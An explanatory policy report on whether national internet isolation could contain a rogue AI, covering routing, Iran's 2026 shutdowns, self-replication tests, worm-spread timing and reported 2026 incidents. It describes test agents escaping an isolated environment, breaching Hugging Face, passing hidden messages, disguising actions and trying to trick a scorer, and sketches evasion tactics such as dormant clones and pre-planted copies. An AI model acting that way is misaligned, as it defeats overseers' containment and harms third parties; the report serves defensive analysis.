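# National internet isolation and kill switches as tools for containing a rogue AI

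## How a country is connected to the internet, and what isolation means

National internet isolation means stopping traffic between one country's networks and all foreign ones, while traffic inside the country may continue. Governments have used it, along with blunter kinds of internet shutdown, mainly to control their own populations during unrest. Egypt and Libya cut themselves off in 2011, and Iran did so twice in 2026. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka's *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) dates the Iranian shutdowns to January 8 to 25 and March 1 to May 26, the second coming as a war with the United States and Israel began. More recently, a handful of researchers have asked whether network cuts could contain an artificial intelligence that operates outside human control and copies itself from machine to machine. There is no recorded case of a country making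 a cut for that purpose. Engineers' knowledge of national cuts comes from censorship and political control, so any claim about AI is an inference from that experience.

### One request across a border

When a person in Poland opens a website whose server is in Brazil, the browser starts with a name, such as example.org. The equipment that moves data across the internet uses numerical addresses, so the computer first queries the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory spread over many machines that turns names into addresses. At the top of this directory are 13 root servers, run by 12 organisations, with nearly 2,000 copies around the world. These figures come from *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, in which Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, examined what it would take to shut down the whole internet. Most lookups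 never reach a root server, because servers lower down store recent answers. Vermeer expects that if every root server failed at once, it would take about a day before most lookups failed too. A program that already has the numerical address doesn't need the DNS, which is one reason to doubt that breaking it would do much against a capable AI.

With the address in hand, the computer splits its request into packets and sends them to the household's internet provider. The provider's network is an autonomous system (AS), a network under one operator with its own routing policy, and the internet consists of autonomous systems joined together. APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026), an annual review from the registry that hands out addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, puts their number at 77,900 in January 2026. Only 11,400 of them carry traffic on behalf of others; the remaining 66,500 sit at the edge.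 (Vermeer gives a total of about 200,000. APNIC's figure counts networks that actually appear in the routing table, so it is the better guide here.)

The Polish provider probably has no direct line to the Brazilian network, so it passes the packets to a neighbouring network, which passes them to another, until they arrive. Networks often make these handovers at an internet exchange point (IXP), a site where many networks connect and exchange traffic. In this case, one might be in Frankfurt and another in São Paulo. Estimates of the number of exchange points range from about 1,000 to more than 1,500, but a few very large ones carry a disproportionate share of international traffic. Buildings like these are physical weak points. In July 2025 a fire at the Ramses Central telecommunications building in Cairo killed four people, disrupted internet service in Egypt and led the stock exchange to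 suspend trading for a time. Connections could also be cut outside the exchange points. Large content companies run private links between networks, and some have their own undersea cables, so a good deal of traffic never passes through a public exchange.

The packets travel between Europe and Brazil through a submarine cable. More than 600 such cables were in service or planned in early 2025, and Vermeer cites an industry estimate that submarine cables carry over 99% of traffic between continents. Neighbouring countries can also connect by fibre over land. Satellites carry far less traffic, but they matter for isolation because a rooftop dish can link a user to a foreign network without using any cable in the country.

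Somewhere on this route the packets leave Poland through an international gateway, a network that carries traffic into and out of a country. The number of gateways and who owns them vary widely between countries. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka name two in Iran: the state's Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), which domestic operators depend on for their foreign connections, and a research institute. The United States is at the other end of the range. The Belfer Center's *The Saga of the 'Internet Kill Switch'* cites an assessment by network analysts at Dyn Research that the country, with over 40 internet service providers, would be extremely resistant to disconnection. Iran can send a disconnection order to one state company, but an American order would have to go to dozens of private firms, and each would have to carry it out properly.

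### Announcing a route is not the same as forwarding traffic

None of the networks on the way has a map of the whole internet. They find the path through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), in which each network announces routes to its neighbours. The Brazilian network announces a block of addresses, called a prefix, to the networks next to it. A router that receives the announcement compares the new path with any it already holds for that prefix. If the new path is better, the router writes the next stop into its forwarding table and announces the prefix to its own neighbours, with itself as the next stop. The announcements spread this way until a router in Poland has an entry for the prefix.

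When a network withdraws a prefix, meaning it stops announcing it, its neighbours look for another stored path. A neighbour that finds one switches to it, and a neighbour that finds none passes the withdrawal on. If every network bordering a country loses its path to the country's prefixes, foreign routers have no route for packets addressed there.

BGP messages carry information about paths but none of the users' data. Routers forward that data separately, looking up where to send each packet when it arrives. An operator can therefore leave every BGP announcement in place and still stop the traffic by adding a null route, a forwarding table entry that discards packets for certain addresses. A router in Poland would still find a path to a country isolated this way and send packets along it, but the country's gateway would discard them.

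Iran's gateway company did this in 2026. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that 80 to 88% of the address blocks allocated to Iran stayed announced during the shutdowns, while the number of Iranian machines visible to an internet-wide scan fell by about 98% in January and further in March. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) reports that about 98% of the address space remained routed after January 8, while test packets from outside got no replies. The 80 to 88% figure is probably lower because its total includes the 12 to 20% of Iran's allocated blocks that are not announced even in normal times.

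Someone watching only the routing tables would have wrongly concluded that Iran was online. A government that wanted to keep something out therefore could not use routing tables to confirm a cut. It would have to send test packets across the border and see whether they arrive.

### Four things that people call a kill switch

The phrase "internet kill switch" is used for four different measures, which would have quite different effects on an AI system. *Internet Kill Switches Demystified* (Rothenberger, Asoni and colleagues, 2017) traces the phrase to countries that cut their own connections (Egypt, Libya, Syria and Iraq), but uses it for a hostile act, in which one state disables another's access by abusing the central cryptographic keys of newer routing and naming protocols. In Washington, the phrase has been applied to bills, from 2010 onwards, that would have let the president order providers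 to disconnect particular websites or stop the flow of information from particular countries.

A full national blackout stops domestic traffic as well as foreign traffic. Copies of an AI already running inside the country would lose contact with each other, which no measure at the border can achieve. But hospitals, banks and power companies would also lose their connections, and officials would have to organise the response without the network.

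A country can isolate itself while keeping domestic service, as Iran did from March to May 2026. Iran has spent close to 20 years building its National Information Network (NIN), a state-run domestic network that works without foreign connections. Domestic services stayed up on it while the gateway discarded foreign traffic. The government also used an allow-list, which blocks everyone except approved users, to keep selected officials and media connected abroad. Russia's parliament passed a "sovereign internet" law in 2019 aimed at a similar separation. News reports often call Iran's shutdown a blackout, which blurs the difference between it and a true one. *Countering Misinformation* (2026), from ASL19, a group that works on internet freedom in Iran, objects to the term "domestic internet" on the grounds that the internet is global by definition and a network without the rest of the world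 is an intranet. That is a fair point about what Iranians lost, but containment depends on whether packets cross the border, and an allow-list still lets some through.

Filtering at the border lets most traffic through and blocks the rest according to its address, protocol or content. China's Great Firewall is the best-known example. Filtering costs the economy far less than cutting the country off, but it depends on recognising what to block, and nobody yet knows what a rogue AI's traffic would look like.

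The last of the four is a shutdown of the global internet, the option that Vermeer examined and largely gave up on. He considered three ways of doing it:

- Most of the backbone networks, those that reach the whole internet through free agreements with each other, could withdraw all their routes at once. Many of them are outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up paths through smaller networks.
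- All 12 root server operators could shut down. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this more tractable, but stored answers and numerical addresses would keep much of the traffic moving.
- People could physically disconnect exchange points and cables. Vermeer thinks it impossible to do this completely in any useful time.

He deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as network segmentation, so his paper does not settle whether a single country could isolate itself. He does mention in passing that the United States might be separated from the rest of the world if the American backbone networks all withdrew their routes. But he also notes that content companies own private cables, which makes even that uncertain.

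### What counts as a rogue AI

Vermeer defines a loss-of-control event as one in which AI systems "operate in ways not intended by developers or users and outside human control". He calls a system responsible for such an event a rogue AI. The definition has no threshold of harm, but he assumes that the system is spreading around the world, or likely to, and that it presents an imminent and catastrophic danger.

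The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research, defines loss of control as cases in which one or more general-purpose AI systems escape everyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a slightly different test, that there is no clear path to regaining control. It also covers cases in which people passively hand control over to AI systems. Cutting the network would do little against passive loss of control, because people have chosen to depend on the systems concerned.

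Vermeer's wider definition is more useful for deciding whether to cut connections at the border. A cut does the most good early, before the system has copied itself onto machines in the country, but a government learns only later whether control will be extremely costly to regain. The wider definition also covers minor incidents, for which closing the border would be absurd, so a government would still need to judge separately how serious an incident is.

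Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some consider extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report itself, from February 2026, concluded that systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control. Some of its evidence was already old, such as a chart of performance on tasks related to self-replication that covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, finds "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios and treats that as a reason to keep monitoring the abilities that would make them possible.

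### Containing is not destroying

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, and can run anywhere that has the file and enough computing power. Cutting a network connection does not delete the file. Vermeer therefore writes that a global shutdown through BGP would "contain, but not eradicate" a rogue AI. The shutdown could stop the AI from copying itself further and from coordinating its copies, but people would then have to remove it another way.

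Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, builds a plan for such incidents around this separation. Containment takes away what the system needs to operate freely, such as networks, data centres or power, but the system may survive in a confined state. "Threat neutralization" removes the system itself and has to happen before anyone relaxes the containment, because restoring the connections first would return the danger to roughly its earlier level. Gruetzemacher's containment measures include national network segmentation, which he suggests preparing in advance as a kind of circuit-breaker for accidental incidents, for example when many AI agents set each other off faster than people can intervene. Against a system that actively resists control, he would use network shutdowns as one step in a series of increasingly severe measures.

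National isolation would contain a rogue AI less than either author has in mind. Abroad, the AI would keep its computers, electricity and connections to every other country. The cut would stop new copies and instructions from entering the isolated country over the network, and would sever contact between any copies already inside and those outside. The copies inside may keep running, and may keep spreading if domestic service continues.

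Gruetzemacher orders the work as computer security teams already do for ordinary intrusions: detection, verification, containment, neutralization and recovery. For a government that chose isolation, containment would involve several jobs. Officials would have to judge that the threat is real and estimate how fast it is moving. Someone with the legal power to do so would have to order the cut, and the gateway operators would have to carry it out by withdrawing routes, discarding packets or filtering. Essential services would then have to run on domestic connections alone while engineers tested the border for leaks and security teams searched the country's own machines for copies. The harm from the cut would grow throughout, and would be weighed differently in a war. Lifting the cut comes last, and is difficult in a way that lifting a global one would not be. The government cannot clean up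 other countries' networks, so when it can safely reconnect depends largely on what those countries have managed to do.

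## What isolation would have to stop

A rogue AI running on computers abroad could use another country's network to send copies of itself in, pass messages between copies, rent or steal computing power, and carry out attacks. Stopping traffic at the border interferes with all four. The extent depends on whether any part of the AI is already inside the country, which the government may not know when it has to decide whether to cut the connection.

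### Copies, messages, computing power and targets

Copies of itself are the largest things the AI would have to move, because each one needs the model's weights. A model with 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights file) takes up about 15 gigabytes if each parameter is compressed to half a byte. A good home connection downloads that much in about 20 minutes, though the largest models are many times bigger. An AI agent also includes an ordinary program that carries out the model's decisions, for example by running commands or opening web pages. This program is small and can run on a different machine from the weights. A rogue AI could therefore plant only the program in a country and keep the weights in a data centre abroad, sending each decision across the border as a few lines of text. Cutting the country's internet connections at the border would keep out both weights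 and programs, and would leave any program already planted there with only the instructions stored in it, if it had any.

Copies would send each other messages to share stolen passwords or divide up work. These messages are tiny, and any service that two copies can both read from and write to could carry them. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had left notes for each other the month before in an internal service for distributing software, although it had meant to keep them apart. A cut with an allow-list might therefore fail to stop such messages even if it blocked nearly all traffic, because one approved foreign site that accepts uploads could keep the copies in touch.

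Isolating a country would hardly reduce the computing power available to a rogue AI abroad unless that country hosts a large share of the world's data centres. The AI might rent servers there with money it had earned or stolen, or break into them. A cut would put those servers out of its reach, but it could rent or break into others elsewhere.

The targets are hospitals, banks, power companies and ministries, along with people whom an AI could deceive or persuade online. A cut would help most broadly here, because even an AI that cannot copy itself could attack a hospital from abroad. However, the cut would protect only systems and data inside the country. If a ministry stored its records with a foreign cloud provider, they would remain exposed and the ministry would lose access to them.

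### Where the system is when the border closes

If the AI is entirely abroad, a cut that stopped all cross-border traffic would keep it from using the country's machines for any purpose. The AI could still get in on a storage device that someone carried across the border, or over a link that survived the cut, and it could still do harm abroad that reached the country through trade. Otherwise, isolation would fully protect the country for as long as the cut lasted.

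Isolation is also attractive in this case because nobody has to find the AI. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024), from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, considers AI agents that multiply and acquire resources outside human control. According to a machine-written summary, Pulse Augur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down stealthy clusters of such agents. METR nevertheless put more emphasis on general abilities, such as adaptation and autonomy, than on a specific test threshold for replication. If hidden clusters abroad are that hard to shut down, a country has some reason to cut itself off from them instead. A cluster already inside the country would present the same difficulty.

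An AI with a foothold in the country is harder to stop, and how much harder depends on the foothold. Cutting the country off would make a stolen password, or a program whose weights are abroad, useless or nearly useless. But it would only separate a complete copy, with its own weights and a machine to run on, from the copies outside, and that copy could go on attacking domestic targets. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might also install dormant clones on scattered devices and start again when the containment is relaxed. Watching the network would not reveal a dormant clone, because it sends no traffic.

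If the AI began inside the country, for example in a laboratory's data centre, cutting the country's international connections would mainly protect other countries. The AI would lose foreign computing power and foreign targets but keep the domestic ones. The United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, is among the countries most likely to be in this position and among the hardest to disconnect. Disconnecting the laboratory's data centre would do more good than closing the border and cause far less disruption, provided the system had not already spread beyond it. If it had, a national cut might still slow its spread to other countries, but the government would be asking its citizens to accept the disruption to protect people abroad.

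### Weights that are already in the country

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine. Copies of popular ones are already on servers and laptops in most countries. The weights of many models therefore don't have to cross the border, although the case for isolation against an AI abroad assumes they do. A closed model, by contrast, normally runs only on computers that its developer controls, and outsiders reach it over the internet.

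A downloaded copy on a university server does nothing until someone runs it, and then mostly does what it is asked, so it is not itself a rogue AI. But a rogue AI abroad that was built on an open-weight model would not need to send the 15-gigabyte model into the country. It could send a small program with instructions to use the copy already there, and sending it once, before the cut, would be enough. Someone in the country could also set up a similar system independently, without anything crossing the border.

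Isolation would therefore work best against a closed model whose weights are not yet in the country. That advantage may not last long for any given level of ability, because open models catch up with closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the lag at four to eight months, citing outside data. The institute also found open-weight models particularly hard to safeguard. Users can cheaply remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the developer cannot patch a file on other people's machines. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI said that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match the abilities its own agents had shown.

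Researchers have already built a prototype worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, around open-weight AI models. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes the prototype, built at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow. It uses a model to break into a computer, then runs the model on that computer's graphics processors to work out how to infect the next one. A worm that relied on a commercial model would stop when the company closed its account or when a border cut separated it from the company's servers. The prototype doesn't need the company's account or servers, so a copy already inside the country before the cut could keep running afterwards. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026), published by Live Science, reports that experts disagreed about how alarming this is.

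The AI also needs somewhere to run. Large domestic data centres could run the biggest models, so a country that has them offers more to an AI that is already inside. But recent work at Anthropic suggests that having few data centres may not make a country safe. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, looked at whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură* adds that the researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model spread over 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, or roughly $825 in all. In a separate experiment on a virtual network, one model directed the spread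 of another to all eight available machines in four runs out of five.

Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. Only the larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, and they did so in simplified tests from which the researchers had removed some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, with replicators that carry their own weights possible soon after. They expect such replicators to spread slowly, doubling in number over days.

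Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration" in the post, as quoted in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). Other sceptics argued that models are too big to move around efficiently and could not find enough computing power to operate independently. The television boxes partly address the second objection by showing that a mid-sized model can run on pooled consumer hardware, but they don't show that an AI could take over thousands of strangers' boxes and keep them. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), thought the scenario reasonable to consider but said that nobody yet knows how likely it is. Even with that uncertainty, a government cannot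 assume that having few data centres would deprive an AI already inside the country of the computing power it needs.

### What AI systems have done in tests

The longest series of measurements comes from *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute. It divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, getting a copy running on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and persisting on those machines without coming back under human control. Its 20 evaluations include signing up for a cloud computing account and copying weights to an outside server past security measures. The hardest to pass in the first round was an identity check of the kind that banks use, for which the agent had to produce a fake identity document and a matching photograph. The tests run in a closed environment, with simulated versions of many outside services.

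The institute tested the steps separately and did not test the whole process. A model that fails at the steps probably cannot replicate in the wild, but one that passes them all might still fail when it has to do them in sequence, undetected, against real defences. In the first published round, the best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, but on only 9 when the institute used their hardest versions.

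The later *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute still thought the models were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions, and it had no evidence of any model spontaneously attempting to. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing copies on new machines and keeping access to them. Those weaknesses matter for isolation, because a copy that enters a country before the border closes is a much smaller problem if it cannot maintain itself there. *SOCK* (2025), a separate benchmark, also found significant obstacles to persistent self-replication, including that models lost track of what they were doing over long tasks.

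All of these results are from 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. The website Live in the Future describes more recent tests in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had agents break into remote computers and install copies of themselves, including across national borders. The success rate of the best models rose from 6% to 81% within a year. The computers had known types of weakness, and a test counted as a success if the copy worked on the remote computer, whether or not it could have survived a search by people trying to delete it. Still, the tests suggest that current systems can copy themselves between countries.

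### The breaches of 2026

The most serious incident so far happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, not whether they could replicate. It had switched off some safeguards and put the agents in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI says agents reached the public internet from July 8 onwards. Between July 11 and 13, they took control of parts of the live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private collections of its code. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, running with fewer safeguards than the version OpenAI sells, also took part.

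METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The details may change, because the researchers had to rely on AI agents they call often unreliable for much of the reading, and some of the communication was missing from their data.

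Three of the four uses of a network appear in this incident. The agents attacked a target, passed messages, and made some use of other people's computers, storing material in an account at one outside company and relaying traffic through an application hosted by another. OpenAI had launched them on machines it controlled, and they had not spread by themselves, so it could stop them by ending their runs and locking away the weights. A border cut would have worked well against a system like this. If a country had cut its connections to other countries on July 10, the agents could not have attacked anything in it. But Hugging Face did not disclose the breach until July 16, three days after the attack had ended, so no government would have had a reason to act in time.

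The weeks around the breach also show how hard it is to know where an AI has got to. OpenAI's monitoring picked up odd activity by its agents on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5 the company discovered that someone had taken over an internal service, and it resumed the tests two days later. It did not discover its agents' connection with Hugging Face until July 20. By July 23 staff had reported that everything using that family of models was shut down, but on July 29 they found and stopped one more version. The records were also not entirely reliable. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI had these difficulties even though it owned the machines and had the logs. A government trying to establish that an AI was still wholly abroad would have to search millions of computers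 that belong to other people, so it should probably plan as if something has already got in.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. According to BTW Media, this happened in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests had left a connection open. Anthropic found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. People in any country can download code published this way, and their copies remain after the country cuts its internet connections to the outside.

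Anthropic later found a fourth incident and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found no other case as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare at one company, but the search relied on an AI model for the second stage and could cover only activity that Anthropic had recorded.

None of these systems had to keep itself running while people tried to remove it. AI that replicates by itself was still a prospect when Engadget published *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) on October 31, and nobody had publicly reported an AI system that sustained itself across borders despite efforts to remove it. The absence of reports is stronger evidence against fast-spreading systems, whose traffic network operators would probably notice, than against a few quiet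 copies on machines that nobody has checked.

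## How fast the cut would have to come

Conventional computer worms, which carry no AI model, provide the closest evidence on how quickly a government would need to cut its connections. The fastest have spread around the world in minutes. In one early case, engineers responded by disconnecting a whole network from its neighbour.

### The Morris worm and the military network

In 1988, two of the main American networks were ARPANET, which linked universities and research laboratories, and MILNET, which linked military sites. Traffic passed between them at a handful of points called mail bridges. On the evening of November 2, Robert T. Morris released a worm that exploited flaws in common Unix programs and guessed weak passwords. *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), which the US government's National Computer Security Center compiled within two weeks, reconstructs the next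 few days hour by hour.

Cornell University detected the worm at 5 p.m. Eastern time. At 11:45 p.m. it entered a computer at the Army Ballistic Research Laboratory, and by 4 a.m. it was on about 1,000 machines. MILNET's monitoring centre monitored the network constantly but saw nothing unusual, because the worm's activity looked like that of ordinary machines. Outsiders alerted its staff early on Thursday morning. Engineers closed the mail bridges at 11:30 a.m. and reopened them at 11 a.m. the next day.

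These times are approximate. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) puts the worm's release at 6 p.m., an hour after Cornell had supposedly noticed it. But the cut clearly came too late to keep the worm out of MILNET, because the worm had reached an army computer almost 12 hours earlier.

The cut also hindered the repair, because university researchers were distributing their fixes over the same networks that the worm was using. Eric Allman, who wrote the mail program that the worm exploited, recalled in Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20* that disconnecting broke the main communications channel and slowed recovery. A warning posted from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT. The post-mortem meeting recommended a bank of telephone lines for distributing fixes in future. The worm was still active after the bridges reopened, and a decoy machine at the army laboratory caught a live copy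 about 13 hours later.

### Code Red and Slammer

The Code Red worm attacked Microsoft web servers by trying internet addresses at random. Its first version, from July 12, 2001, spread slowly because a mistake made every copy try the same addresses. A corrected version appeared on July 19 and infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, peaking at over 2,000 a minute. Microsoft had released a patch more than three weeks earlier. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, estimated that each infected server found 1.8 others per hour early on, which implies a doubling time of about 23 minutes. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, put the doubling time at 37 minutes.

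Slammer, in January 2003, spread far faster. According to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (2003), the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The whole worm fitted into a single packet, and an infected machine could send copies without waiting for a reply, so only its bandwidth limited how fast it could send them.

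Many sites began filtering out Slammer's packets within an hour. Conditions were unusually favourable, because the worm was easy to recognise and used a channel that carried little else of importance. The filters relieved congestion but, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm*, did nothing to limit the spread, because nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected. A worm could spread much faster than Slammer did. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* reports a simulation in which a similar worm, with a list of targets prepared in advance, infected 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds.

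### What it would have taken to stop Code Red

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), simulated how quickly defenders would have to react to a worm. They borrowed a model from the study of infectious disease. If *i* is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, it grows at the rate

$$\frac{di}{dt} = \beta\, i\,(1 - i)$$

where β is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. At first 1 − *i* is close to 1 and growth is exponential. Later it slows, because more and more attempts hit machines that already have the worm. For a worm that tries addresses at random, β equals the number of attempts per second multiplied by the share of all addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. Code Red made about 10 attempts a second, and 360,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses were vulnerable. In the model, each infected machine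 therefore needed about 20 minutes to find a new victim.

The researchers called a defence fully effective if it was 95% certain to limit the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. Blacklisting, which blocks traffic from each machine known to be infected, met this standard only if every network was notified of an infection within 20 minutes, before the machine infected another. Content filtering blocks any packet that contains the worm's code. Because one warning is enough to stop every copy, defenders had two hours to start filtering. But for a worm that made 1,000 attempts to spread each second, even content filtering had to start within two minutes.

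All these times assume that every network takes part. The researchers also simulated partial participation, using a map of the internet from the day of the outbreak and a two-hour reaction time. Filtering by the 20 largest networks confined Code Red to a minority of vulnerable machines, and filtering by the 40 largest kept it to less than 5% of them. Filters around customer networks were much less effective. The worm still reached over a quarter of its targets when three-quarters of all autonomous systems took part. The 100 largest networks covered 99.7% of the paths, but a worm ten times as fast as Code Red still infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines through the remaining 0.3%, however quickly the networks reacted.

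A national cut is in some ways easier than putting a filter in every network. It doesn't require a list of infected machines or a recognisable piece of code, and only the country's own gateways have to block traffic. But unlike those filters, it does nothing about copies already inside the country, so to keep an AI out altogether, a government would have to make the cut before the first copy arrived.

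### A worked example

How long that leaves depends on how many copies exist, how fast they multiply and how much of the internet is in the country. During the exponential phase, the number of copies after *t* hours is

$$N(t) = N_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

where *N*₀ is the number at the start and *d* is the doubling time in hours. Suppose that there are ten copies, that they double every six hours, and that 2% of the machines they can reach are in the country. (Britain had 2.02% of Slammer's known victims.) After 24 hours there are 160 copies, of which 3.2 would be in the country on average. If each copy lands at random, the chance that none is there is *e* to the power of −3.2, or about 4%. Had the government closed the border after six hours, there would have been 20 copies, 0.4 expected inside, and a 67% chance of none.

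| Time of the cut | Copies if they double every 6 hours | Chance that none is inside | Copies if they double every 24 hours | Chance that none is inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 82% | 10 | 82% |
| 6 hours | 20 | 67% | 12 | 79% |
| 12 hours | 40 | 45% | 14 | 75% |
| 24 hours | 160 | 4% | 20 | 67% |
| 48 hours | 2,560 | almost 0% | 40 | 45% |

To have an even chance of keeping every copy out, the government would have to cut the connection within about 11 hours if the copies double every six hours, or 43 hours if they double every day. The country's share of the internet matters as much. CAIDA (2001), a research group that measures the internet, found that 43% of the machines infected by Code Red were in the United States. A country with that share has about a 1% chance that none of the first ten copies is inside it. A country with 0.1% of the machines would still have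 an 85% chance of containing no copies after 24 hours, even if they doubled every six hours.

A cut that comes too late to keep the AI out may still slow it down. Copies that picked targets at random would waste 98% of their attempts on foreign machines they could no longer reach, and their doubling time inside the country would rise from six hours to more than 12 days. Copies that looked for domestic targets would slow down very little. Code Red II, an August 2001 worm unrelated to the original Code Red, did something similar, aiming seven of every eight attempts at addresses similar to the infected machine's own, which often belong to machines nearby.

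### Would an AI spread like a worm?

Slammer's packet was 404 bytes long. The 15-gigabyte model described earlier is some 37 million times as large, and it needs a machine that can run it. If an AI spread by picking targets at random, it would slow in direct proportion to the scarcity of such machines. If only one in a thousand of the servers vulnerable to Code Red had been suitable, an infected server would have taken two weeks to find the next one, instead of 20 minutes.

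The fastest published demonstration is in Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). A 27-billion-parameter model running on a machine in Canada broke into a server in the United States and installed a working copy of itself there. That copy did the same in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that crossing a border was no harder for the model than moving within a region. If every copy made another at that pace, ten copies would become about 1,000 in six hours.

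Real spread would almost certainly be slower. The researchers gave every server a data-centre graphics processor and an easy vulnerability, left it undefended, and set up a fixed name under which each copy could find the next target. In separate tests against a single target, the same model succeeded in a third of the runs in which it didn't refuse the task.

The Toronto prototype worm suggests slower spread. It reached roughly half of a 33-machine test network within five days, according to CyberInsider's *Researchers built AI worm that can adapt to infect diverse devices*. If it started from one machine, it doubled about four times, or once every 30 hours. Real spread may be slower still, because most of the experiments left out the slow work of copying the model. The Hacker News' *Researchers Build Self-Replicating AI* (2026) reports that only five of the machines had graphics processors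 and that the worm used a shared pool of processors, which stood in for those it would have taken over. The team tested copying the whole model separately and succeeded in 68.8% of attempts. Zhou and Freeman also estimate that small models would take days to double. On present evidence, the one-day doubling time in the worked example is more realistic than the six-hour one, though the abilities behind it are improving quickly.

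But an AI does not have to choose its targets at random. Staniford and colleagues described worms that start from a "hit list" of 10,000 to 50,000 likely victims, which lets them skip the slow early phase. An AI could compile a list of machines with graphics processors. If it expected governments to close their borders, it could also plant one copy in each of ten countries before making more, and the chances in the table would no longer apply.

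A rogue AI could also delay its activity or spread slowly to avoid being noticed. Code Red II stayed dormant for a day after infecting a machine, so that anyone who checked the logs from around the time the trouble started would find nothing unusual. Staniford and colleagues also considered worms that spread slowly inside normal traffic, which they thought could arguably take over 10 million machines. *Inside the Slammer Worm* estimates that if Slammer had stopped after ten minutes, defenders would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. Slow spread therefore gives a government more time only if somebody notices it early.

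### Adding up the delays

Nobody has measured how long a country would take to close its internet border after an AI first became active. An illustrative timeline is 12 hours to detect the activity, 12 to attribute it to an AI outside human control, six to authorise the cut and two to carry it out (about as long as Iran needed to stop its traffic), for a total of 32 hours. If the copies doubled every six hours, there would be about 400 by then, eight of them in the country, and almost no chance that all had been kept out. If they doubled once a day, there would be 25 copies and a 60% chance that none were in the country.

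Twelve hours for detection is optimistic. OpenAI discovered its agents' connection with Hugging Face 12 days after the agents reached the public internet. If ten copies doubled daily for 12 days, there would be about 41,000, with roughly 800 in the country.

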